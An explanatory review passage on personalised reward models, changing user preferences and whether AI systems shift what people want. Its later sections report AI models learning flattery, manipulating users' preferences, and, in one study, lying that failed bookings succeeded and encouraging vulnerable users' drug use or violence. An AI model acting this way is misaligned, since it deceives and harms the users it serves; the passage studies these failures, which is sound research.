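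Their main language test had four simulated users, who each cared about one of helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness or following instructions. The method predicted their choices correctly 61.5% of the time, against 53.5% for an ordinary reward model. The reward-feature model later scored 61.6% on a similar version of this test. But the same four users had supplied the training data, so the test doesn't show how well either method adapts to new users. In a separate test, the method still beat the ordinary model when the researchers reversed a quarter of the users' answers.

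The method uses only a person's answers, not her age, sex or nationality. Reward features need even less computing power for each user, so a phone could learn the weights without sending the answers to a company. These choices reduce the privacy risk but don't remove it, because preferences can reveal personal facts. An assistant that learns that Ben would pay €50 extra for a kosher meal has probably learned his religion. Removing his name from the weights wouldn't help much if someone could recognise him from a few unusual weights.

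Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, describe each person as a mixture of a few prototypes. If Ana, Ben and Carla were the prototypes, someone who was half Ana and half Carla would pay €35 to save an hour and €10 to avoid a point of discomfort. Everyone shares the prototypes, and only the proportions are individual. In a simplified version of the method, the researchers prove that the error for a new user is at most roughly

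√((D² + DK²)/N) + √(K/m),

where K is the number of prototypes, D is the number of values that describe each option, N is the number of raters and m is the number of answers from the new user. Recruiting more raters shrinks the first part, and asking the new user more questions shrinks the second.

With ten answers from each new user, PAL predicted preferences between text summaries correctly 91.6% of the time, compared with about 55% for earlier methods. However, a simple rule generated the preferences in this dataset. Most users wanted the longer summary and the rest wanted the shorter one, so PAL only had to sort users into two groups. On real people's ratings of images, a single prototype was enough to beat the previous best model. Chen and colleagues suggest that the raters' strict instructions had made them judge alike.

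### People unlike any rater

Suppose a traveller with a bad back would pay €20 to save an hour and €40 to avoid a point of discomfort. No mixture of Ana's, Ben's and Carla's preferences can match hers, because none of them would pay more than €10 for comfort. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL fails for people outside the range of its prototypes, and suggest adding new prototypes as such people appear. A reward-feature model could give her a larger weight on discomfort. But if she cared about carbon emissions and no rater did, the model would probably have no feature for emissions, and it couldn't learn one from her answers.

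More answers may only make such a system more confident in its mistake. Suppose a customer takes the faster trip exactly half the time, but the travel company still assumes that everyone is either hurried or thrifty. After 100 choices, it would calculate that she was almost certainly thrifty and keep predicting that she would take the faster trip only 20% of the time. The company could discover the mistake by comparing its predictions with her actual choices, but not by checking the program's confidence.

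Barreto and colleagues tested a milder mismatch, in which raters and users differed in how often they liked each of the 13 properties. Both models lost accuracy, but the ordinary one lost much more. The users still cared about the same 13 properties as the raters, so the test provides little evidence about people who care about something new.

### Choosing questions and reading examples

Most people won't answer hundreds of questions about themselves, so *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that learns a user's preferences from 10 to 20 well-chosen comparisons. As with reward features, all users share a set of base rewards, and each user has their own weight on each one. After each comparison, the method works out which weights are still plausible for this user. It then generates two new responses for her to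 compare, chosen so that the plausible weights give predictions that differ as much as possible about which one she will prefer. Real users preferred the personalised responses to GPT-4o's usual ones 67% of the time.

In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) introduce few-shot preference optimisation, which puts a few of the user's past choices in the language model's prompt, followed by her new request, instead of giving her weights. Language models can already learn from examples in a prompt to some extent, and the researchers train theirs to do it better. During training, the model is given some of a simulated user's choices and has to predict others. Because real data of this kind are scarce, the researchers used other language models to generate more than a million preferences.

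In the largest test, with 1,500 simulated users, the trained model's answers beat the original model's 82.6% of the time. The win rate rose to 90.3% when the trained model first wrote a description of the user and then used it to answer. A model that received the user's true description won 90.9% of the time. A written description could also help real users, who could read and correct it.

Singh and colleagues point out that N choices between two options can distinguish at most 2^N kinds of user, so eight answers can distinguish up to 256. That assumes perfectly reliable answers. If people's answers match their real preferences only 80% of the time, eight answers contain enough information to distinguish about five kinds.

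The researchers also ran a small study with 25 real people and 11 questions. Participants preferred the personalised answers to the original model's 71% of the time. This could be partly because the answers were better in general, since a model trained without personalisation had also beaten the original 72.4% of the time in the simulated test. But 72% of the time, participants also preferred the personalised answers to those of a model trained on the same varied data without personalisation. An even better comparison would be with answers personalised for someone else.

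*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) studies how a simplified transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, learns a new user's preferences from examples in a prompt. The network averages her choices and applies a fixed conversion, learned in training, to estimate her preferences. Suppose people in the training data typically have a utility gap of 2 between options A and B. If choosing A counts as 1 and choosing B as −1, their average choice is 0.76, so the network learns to multiply by about 2.6. A new user with a gap of 4 has an average choice of 0.96, so the network estimates her gap at only 2.5. More answers from her would not correct the error, because the conversion stays the same.

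Sun and colleagues prove that response times do correct this problem, using the same ratio of average choice to average time as Sawarni and colleagues. Their proof requires several people with the same preferences to answer each question, which is a strange requirement for a method meant to learn about individuals. The fixed conversion causes the problem, and logistic regression avoids it by using the right curve. Given the right features and enough answers, logistic regression can recover a new user's weights from choices alone.

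Response times still helped with a standard transformer, GPT-2. On simulated users unlike those in training, they raised its accuracy from 69.4% to 87.5%. The researchers also used data from 42 real people who chose between pairs of foods. With 16 answers from people outside the training data, accuracy rose from 63.1% without response times to 70.5% with them. With only four answers, it rose from 58.1% to 60.5%.

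The percentages in the table come from different tests, so they can't show which design is best.

| Design | Shared | Individual | Answers used | Simulated users | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward features | Features | Weights | 10–30 | 71–77% correct, against 63% | No test on individuals |
| Variational preference learning | Encoder and reward model | List of numbers | 2–8 | 61% correct, against 53% | No test |
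| PAL | Prototypes | Proportions | 10–20 | 92% correct, against 55% | 71% correct on images, against 68%, for people already in the data |
| Reward factorisation | Base rewards | Weights | 10–20 | Beat an ordinary reward model after 5 answers | Preferred to GPT-4o 67% of the time |
| Few-shot preference optimisation | Language model | Choices in the prompt | 4 or 8 in one test | Preferred to the original model 83–90% of the time | Preferred 71–72% of the time |
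| In-context reward adaptation | Transformer | Choices and response times in the prompt | 4–16 | 88% correct, against 69% without response times | 71% correct, against 63% without response times |

### Why disagreement helps

A personalised reward model can learn from disagreement that would make a single model for everyone less accurate. Suppose a program has to learn, from people's choices between trips that cost the same, which details in a trip's description make it long or uncomfortable. Ana would pay €20 to save an hour and €10 to avoid a point of discomfort, so her choices depend on twice the hours plus the discomfort. If everyone were like Ana, the program could learn this total but not how much of it came from each part. Ben would pay €5 for either, so his choices depend on the hours plus the discomfort. Ana's total minus Ben's is the number of hours, so the program can separate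 the two features by learning from both people.

Kang turns this idea into a theorem about a system that makes recommendations, observes choices and updates its model. The system's regret is the total utility that users lose when it doesn't recommend their favourite option. Kang requires users' weights to vary enough to reveal every difference in the features that could change somebody's best option. Users don't have to disagree about features that could never affect a recommendation.

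If the condition holds, the total regret of a simple system that favours whatever currently looks best never exceeds a fixed limit. If it fails, then for any system in a broad class, there are some preferences for which regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of recommendations. The logarithm grows slowly, only doubling between a thousand recommendations and a million, but the system never completely stops making mistakes.

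The theorem assumes that the group of users is fixed, that they share the same features, and that each user's best option is always better than the next by some minimum amount. But people are often nearly indifferent between two chatbot answers. The theorem also doesn't cover new users, for whom fast learning matters most.

Kang also considers a system that learns from a fixed set of data, and proves that its expected regret falls exponentially as the amount of data grows. The paper presents diversity as necessary for this too, but the theorem as stated assumes only the clear best options and some technical limits on the possible models, so these assumptions may explain much of the result. In a simulation with ten users and 400,000 recommendations, most mistakes came early and total regret soon levelled off. These users met the diversity condition, so the simulation illustrates that diversity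 is enough but doesn't test whether it is necessary.

A company hiring raters should therefore look for people with different tastes and let them express those tastes. Strict instructions like those for the image raters make the data more consistent but hide the differences that a personalised model needs to learn from.

### Flattery and the limits of personalisation

A chatbot that learns what Carla likes may learn to tell her she is right. If she rates answers more highly when they agree with her politics, a reward-feature model could learn a feature for political agreement and give it a large weight. An ordinary reward model can also learn to favour flattery, but it has to fit ratings from people with opposing views. Barreto and colleagues warn that personalisation could encourage flattery and create echo chambers, and Singh and colleagues add that it could amplify harmful views.

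Carla may not want this. Participants in the PRISM study rated factual accuracy far above having a model reflect their own values. If Carla feels the same way, her choices between answers conflict with her stated preference for accuracy, and a system that learns only from her choices will give her something she says she doesn't want.

Barreto and colleagues suggest that companies' guidelines for collecting ratings should distinguish real disagreement about subjective matters from denial of facts and from departures from widely shared ethical norms or scientific consensus. A system could then personalise its tone without learning that some users prefer false claims about vaccines. Somebody still has to decide which questions are subjective, and people disagree about that too.

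Another proposal is to let personalisation choose only among answers that a well-behaved language model has already written. In one experiment, language models wrote 40 answers to each request and the personalised reward model picked one. If all 40 are accurate and ethical, the user's tastes can affect little more than style. But this protection is limited, because the reward model picks the answer it predicts the user will like most, which may be a flattering one. If 5% of the answers a language model writes are flattering, there is an 87% chance that at least one of the 40 will be. Even if only one in a thousand is, the chance is 4%.

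They also point out that designers can add features of their own to a reward-feature model, such as safety and factual accuracy. A designer could give these the same weight for every user, but a user's preference for something else could still be strong enough to outweigh them, just as a saving of €51 outweighed Ben's kosher meal. Removing unacceptable answers before ranking the rest would avoid this, but only as reliably as the system can recognise them.

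These limits matter most when a request would harm someone else. If Ben asks for fake bad reviews of a rival's café, a better model of Ben will only help the chatbot write reviews he likes more. The café's owner never rates the answers, so Ben's reward function includes her interests only if he cares about them. A rule against helping with fraud has to come from somewhere other than Ben's preferences, such as the negotiated norms that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour.

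## Learning preferences that change, sometimes because of the system

An assistant could treat Ana before and after her back injury as two different travellers and learn a set of weights for each. That would work for trips she books and takes on the same day, but not for trips she books before the injury and takes after it. If she buys a non-refundable bus ticket in March to save money and hurts her back before the trip in April, she has to sit on the bus for nine hours with a bad back. When Ana and Ben want different things, they can buy different tickets and object to each other's plans. Ana's later self has to live with her earlier self's choices, and nobody can ask the later one in advance.

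The assistant may also cause some of the change. For example, booking Ana into first class every week might leave her unable to enjoy second class. A system rewarded for satisfying people can therefore increase its reward either by giving them what they want or by changing what they want.

### Four reasons to stop ordering meat

Suppose Carla has used a food delivery app for years, and four out of five of her orders have contained meat. In May she stops ordering it. At least four things could have happened:

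| Explanation | What happened | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed preference | She has come to care more about farm animals | She also stops buying leather, and avoids meat on holiday |
| New information | A doctor told her that her cholesterol is high | She also gives up butter, and goes back to meat if the test turns out to be wrong |
| New situation | Her vegetarian sister is staying, and they share dinner | She still eats meat at work, and orders it again when her sister leaves |
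| Mistake | An update switched on a filter that hides meat dishes | She orders a steak as soon as someone shows her the filter |

Carla's orders in May look the same in all four cases, but the app should respond differently to each. If she cares about animals, it should stop suggesting meat. If she is worried about cholesterol, it should stop suggesting cheese pies too. If her sister is visiting, it should keep its record of what Carla likes when she eats alone. If the filter is the cause, an app that learned "no meat" from her orders would keep hiding the food she wants even after she turned the filter off.

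The first two explanations can be hard to separate. If Carla gave up meat after watching a film about slaughterhouses, she may have always cared about animals and only learned the facts, or the film may have made her care. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, think that Carla's preferences shouldn't normally count as having changed when only her beliefs have, or when she refuses a second breakfast because she is full. But current methods don't distinguish these cases from a change in preferences, so a learned reward function will appear to change in all of them. Distinguishing them creates another problem, because a system could then score well by giving Carla false beliefs. A designer could prevent this by scoring each outcome as Carla would if her beliefs were correct, but then someone has to decide which beliefs are correct.

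In real data, choices reveal little about why a preference changed. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. They analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated comparison 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more tradeoffs.

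The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. Over time, many people came to rely on fewer facts about the patients. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, and then a machine should follow their later answers. But they may also have been tired of the survey, and then it should follow the earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and that researchers should also ask people for their reasons. The reasons people give can be unreliable, as the stocking shoppers showed, but it would still be useful to hear from someone that they had stopped reading the part about waiting lists.

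Researchers can test whether a system copes with changing preferences by simulating users whose reasons for changing are known. *HorizonBench* (2026) generates months of simulated conversations and records the life event behind every change of preference. One event can change several related preferences. The possible answers include the user's old preferences, so the test can detect a system that still relies on them. Because the users are simulated, the test can't show how often real people's preferences change for each reason.

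### Reacting late or reacting to noise

The simplest way to track change is to give old evidence less weight. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, start from a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which utilities can change over time. To estimate today's utilities, they multiply the usual penalty for each recorded choice by

γ^(T − t − 1),

where T is the present, t is when the person made the choice, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9 and Carla orders once a day, yesterday's order has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.9, and an order from eleven days ago about 0.35. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes the standard one, which counts all choices equally.

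Suppose Carla's share of meat orders drops suddenly from 80% to 20%. Because the data here contain only one kind of choice, the model's estimate is the weighted share of meat orders. After n more orders, that estimate averages 20% + 60% × γⁿ. The table shows how long the estimate takes to fall to 50%, and how far it typically differs from 80% by chance if Carla hasn't changed.

| γ | Orders before the estimate falls to 50% | Typical error if nothing has changed |
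|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 23 percentage points |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 percentage points |
| 0.99 | 69 | 3 percentage points |

With γ at 0.5, the app would infer from every salad Carla ordered that she no longer wanted meat. With γ at 0.99, it would keep suggesting steak for over two months after she had stopped wanting it. No value of γ avoids both errors, and the best one depends on how often people's preferences change and how erratic their choices are.

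Son and colleagues found that their method beat standard direct preference optimisation when preferences drifted and matched it when they didn't. But they simulated the drift, for example by switching from one reward model to another partway through the data. Real drift might be slower, or might affect only some of a person's preferences.

A learner can do better if it has some idea of how people change. Suppose the app considers only two possibilities, that Carla still orders meat 80% of the time or that she has just switched to 20%, and gives the switch a 1% probability. A meatless order is four times as likely if she has switched. One such order raises the probability of a switch to only 4%, but four in a row raise it to 72% and five to 91%. The app can then ignore an occasional salad and still react within a week. The obvious source for the 1% and the 20% is other people who have given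 up meat, so a machine in the first role also has to learn how people change.

Some changes in preference don't last. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) examined 1,554 records of individual users' interest in a category over time. In 77% of them the user kept coming back, in 13% the interest faded, and in 1% it was a short burst. The first few clicks look the same whether the user has a passing need or the start of a lasting interest. The records cover what people engaged with, so interest may also appear to fade because the platform stopped showing the category.

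Discounting also works badly when an old situation returns. If Carla's sister stays for two months, an app with γ at 0.9 will give almost no weight to its earlier evidence of what Carla likes by the time her sister leaves. It would do better to store "no meat when her sister is here" and keep the earlier evidence for after the visit.

### Which self should the machine serve?

Even a perfect record of how someone's preferences change wouldn't settle which of them a machine should satisfy. Carroll and colleagues study this question by assuming that the designer already has that record. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an agent that acts step by step. It consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a fixed reward function. Their version, the dynamic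 reward Markov decision process, adds the person's state of mind, θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and moods. An action can change both the world and the person, with probability

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

where s is the state of the world, a is the action, and s′ and θ′ are the next state of the world and the next state of mind. Each state of mind has its own reward function, which also scores what happens when the person is in a different state of mind. A sober man can therefore have a view about what his friends should do when he is drunk.

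In one paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist for the next day, and leaving him alone returns him to normal.

| Who is judging | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was | 10 | −100 |
| Bob the conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system runs for three days and Bob starts out normal. If every day is scored by his initial preferences, leaving him alone scores 30 and showing him theories every day scores −300, so the system leaves him alone. If each day is scored by his preferences on that day, leaving him alone still scores 30, but showing him theories scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system shows him theories. If every day is scored by his final preferences, showing him theories scores 300, because by then he approves of all three days.

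Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods resemble these standards. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time resemble the day-by-day standard, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. RLHF resembles the final standard, because raters judge an answer after reading it, and so it can reward an answer for winning the rater over. Training a reward model once and then optimising against it for a long time resembles the initial standard.

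Using Bob's initial preferences protects him in this example, but only because the system learned them before he became a conspiracy theorist. If it had learned them afterwards, it would keep him one. Even if he stopped being one for a day, it would show him more conspiracy theories against his wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining wouldn't necessarily help, since Bob would ask for more conspiracy theories.

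Serving someone's initial preferences can also make him miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition urges him to write. He becomes a poet, hates it and wants to stop, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have approved.

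The remaining option is to pick the preferences that the person would endorse on reflection, or that seem best for some other reason. For Bob, most people would pick the preferences he had before he saw the conspiracy theories. Diana, in another example, is tired and scrolling on her phone, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she is glad, and wants it to nudge her whenever she is tired. Carroll and colleagues give this example the same numbers as Bob's. No rule based only on those numbers can favor both the earlier Bob and the later Diana, so anyone who wants to do that has to explain why exercise is a better influence than conspiracy theories.

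### Shorter plans and more cautious standards

A system that never plans ahead has no reason to accept a bad day now for better ones later, so under the day-by-day standard it would leave the normal Bob alone. But it may still influence people when the reward is immediate, as with clickbait, which readers click today and which makes them trust the site less tomorrow. A system that plans further ahead may avoid clickbait, but it has more time to benefit from changing people. If Bob's initial dislike were −300 instead of −100, the day-by-day standard would protect him from a system that plans over three days but not from one that plans over five. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for simple cases with two states of mind. If a person can be happier on average after an irreversible change than she could ever be without it, by her own rating at the time, a system that plans far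 enough ahead will bring it about.

Two of their other standards depend on how the person would have changed without the system. One judges every action by the preferences the person would have had in that case. Under this standard, the system still pushes Derek into poetry, because he would have kept his ambition without it. The other forbids the system from altering how the person changes at all, which often leaves the system with nothing useful to do.

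They also propose a standard that permits influence only if, in every state of mind the person could reach, they would rate the result at least as highly as the result of doing nothing. Among the options that pass, the system picks one that no other passing option beats in all of those states of mind. Under this rule, the system leaves Bob alone and doesn't make Derek a poet. The rule also prevents the trainer from nudging Diana, because she objects when she is tired. In many settings, doing nothing is the only option that passes.

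In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) reply that this is too conservative, since influence is unavoidable and often good. They would let a system try to improve people's wellbeing within limits on how much it may shift their preferences and beliefs, how much conflict it may create between their short-term wants and their deeper values, and how much they may regret the outcome. The regret limit wouldn't help Bob, because it uses his preferences at the end, when he regrets nothing, so the limits on shifting his beliefs would have to protect him. Somebody must set those limits, and a limit tight enough to stop the conspiracy theories might also stop a good teacher. Kanwal and Tran have only sketched their proposal and have not tested it.

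*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) takes up another approach, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal that people should decide by a weighted combination of their past, present and expected future values. A system that learns only from someone's history gives her future values no weight. Under Pettigrew's proposal, the system should turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist if that future self gets more than about 35% of the weight. The paper suggests that a machine could partly avoid lock-in by updating its model of the user quickly, but such a machine will also quickly adopt preferences it has caused.

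*Learning (meta-)preferences* suggests using people's preferences about their own preferences. An addict may want to keep taking a drug, even though without the addiction he would want never to start. Many people who are prejudiced would rather not be. The essay proposes that an AI should treat something as a bias only if the person would agree that it is one. To prevent manipulation, the AI could infer what the person wanted from data it can no longer affect, such as last year's behaviour. It would then gain nothing by changing the person's preferences this year, as long as nobody updates the data next year. But it would also miss any genuine change of mind, and it might still influence which preferences the person endorses by choosing which questions to ask.

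Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single standard will work everywhere. They take some comfort from the fact that people usually find acceptable ways to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of which wishes should count.

### Do systems change what people want?

Experiments with language models show that training can produce such strategies in practice. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes training Llama-3-8B on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. The model learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip. In simulated therapy, some users gave good ratings to a chatbot that encouraged their drug use or violence. Even when only 2% of users rated this way, the model learned to encourage them while giving the others sensible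 advice. Filtering the training data with another language model helped in some cases but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

All the users were language models, and the researchers had written hints of gullibility or dependence into the vulnerable users' descriptions, so vulnerable people may be harder to identify in real life. The study is better evidence that training on approval can produce manipulation than that it changes people's preferences, because most of these tactics exploited what users already wanted or couldn't see.

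The best evidence from real people comes from social media. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to X's algorithmic feed or to a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed. Among these, those who switched to the algorithm were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. Their party loyalty didn't change. Among people who had been using the algorithm, switching it off had no detectable effect on political views.

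This asymmetry may explain why an earlier study, which switched off the algorithms on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election, found no effect on political attitudes. The X algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the algorithm was switched off. A researcher who only switched off the algorithm would miss the change it had already caused. But people who had chosen the chronological feed, which wasn't the default, may respond differently from most users. Opinions about a president are also partly beliefs, so the X study can't show how much of the change was in what people wanted. It also didn't test whether the algorithm promoted conservative posts because this made people easier to engage.

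Four other experiments, with nearly 9,000 people, found that changing the recommendations on a YouTube-like site had limited effects on participants' political views (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*). But participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. These results are good evidence against large, sudden changes, but not against changes that build up over months.

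A recommender can also cause lasting changes in behaviour by updating its model of the user. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomised experiment in which a temporary campaign for a good cause increased people's use of a platform even after the campaign ended. The campaign had prompted people to click on different things, and the recommender adjusted their feeds in response. The evidence suggests that this adaptation, and not persuasion alone, explains the lasting effect. Someone who saw only the clicks might have concluded that the campaign had changed people's tastes, when the change came partly from what the recommender was showing them.

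Evidence about chatbots mostly shows what people like. In two studies reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who had talked to a flattering model rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best, not that it gave the most useful advice. These choices don't show that flattery changed anyone's tastes, because people may have liked it all along. To test whether flattery changes tastes, researchers could randomly give people a flattering or a challenging chatbot for several months, then offer both groups the same choice between the two.
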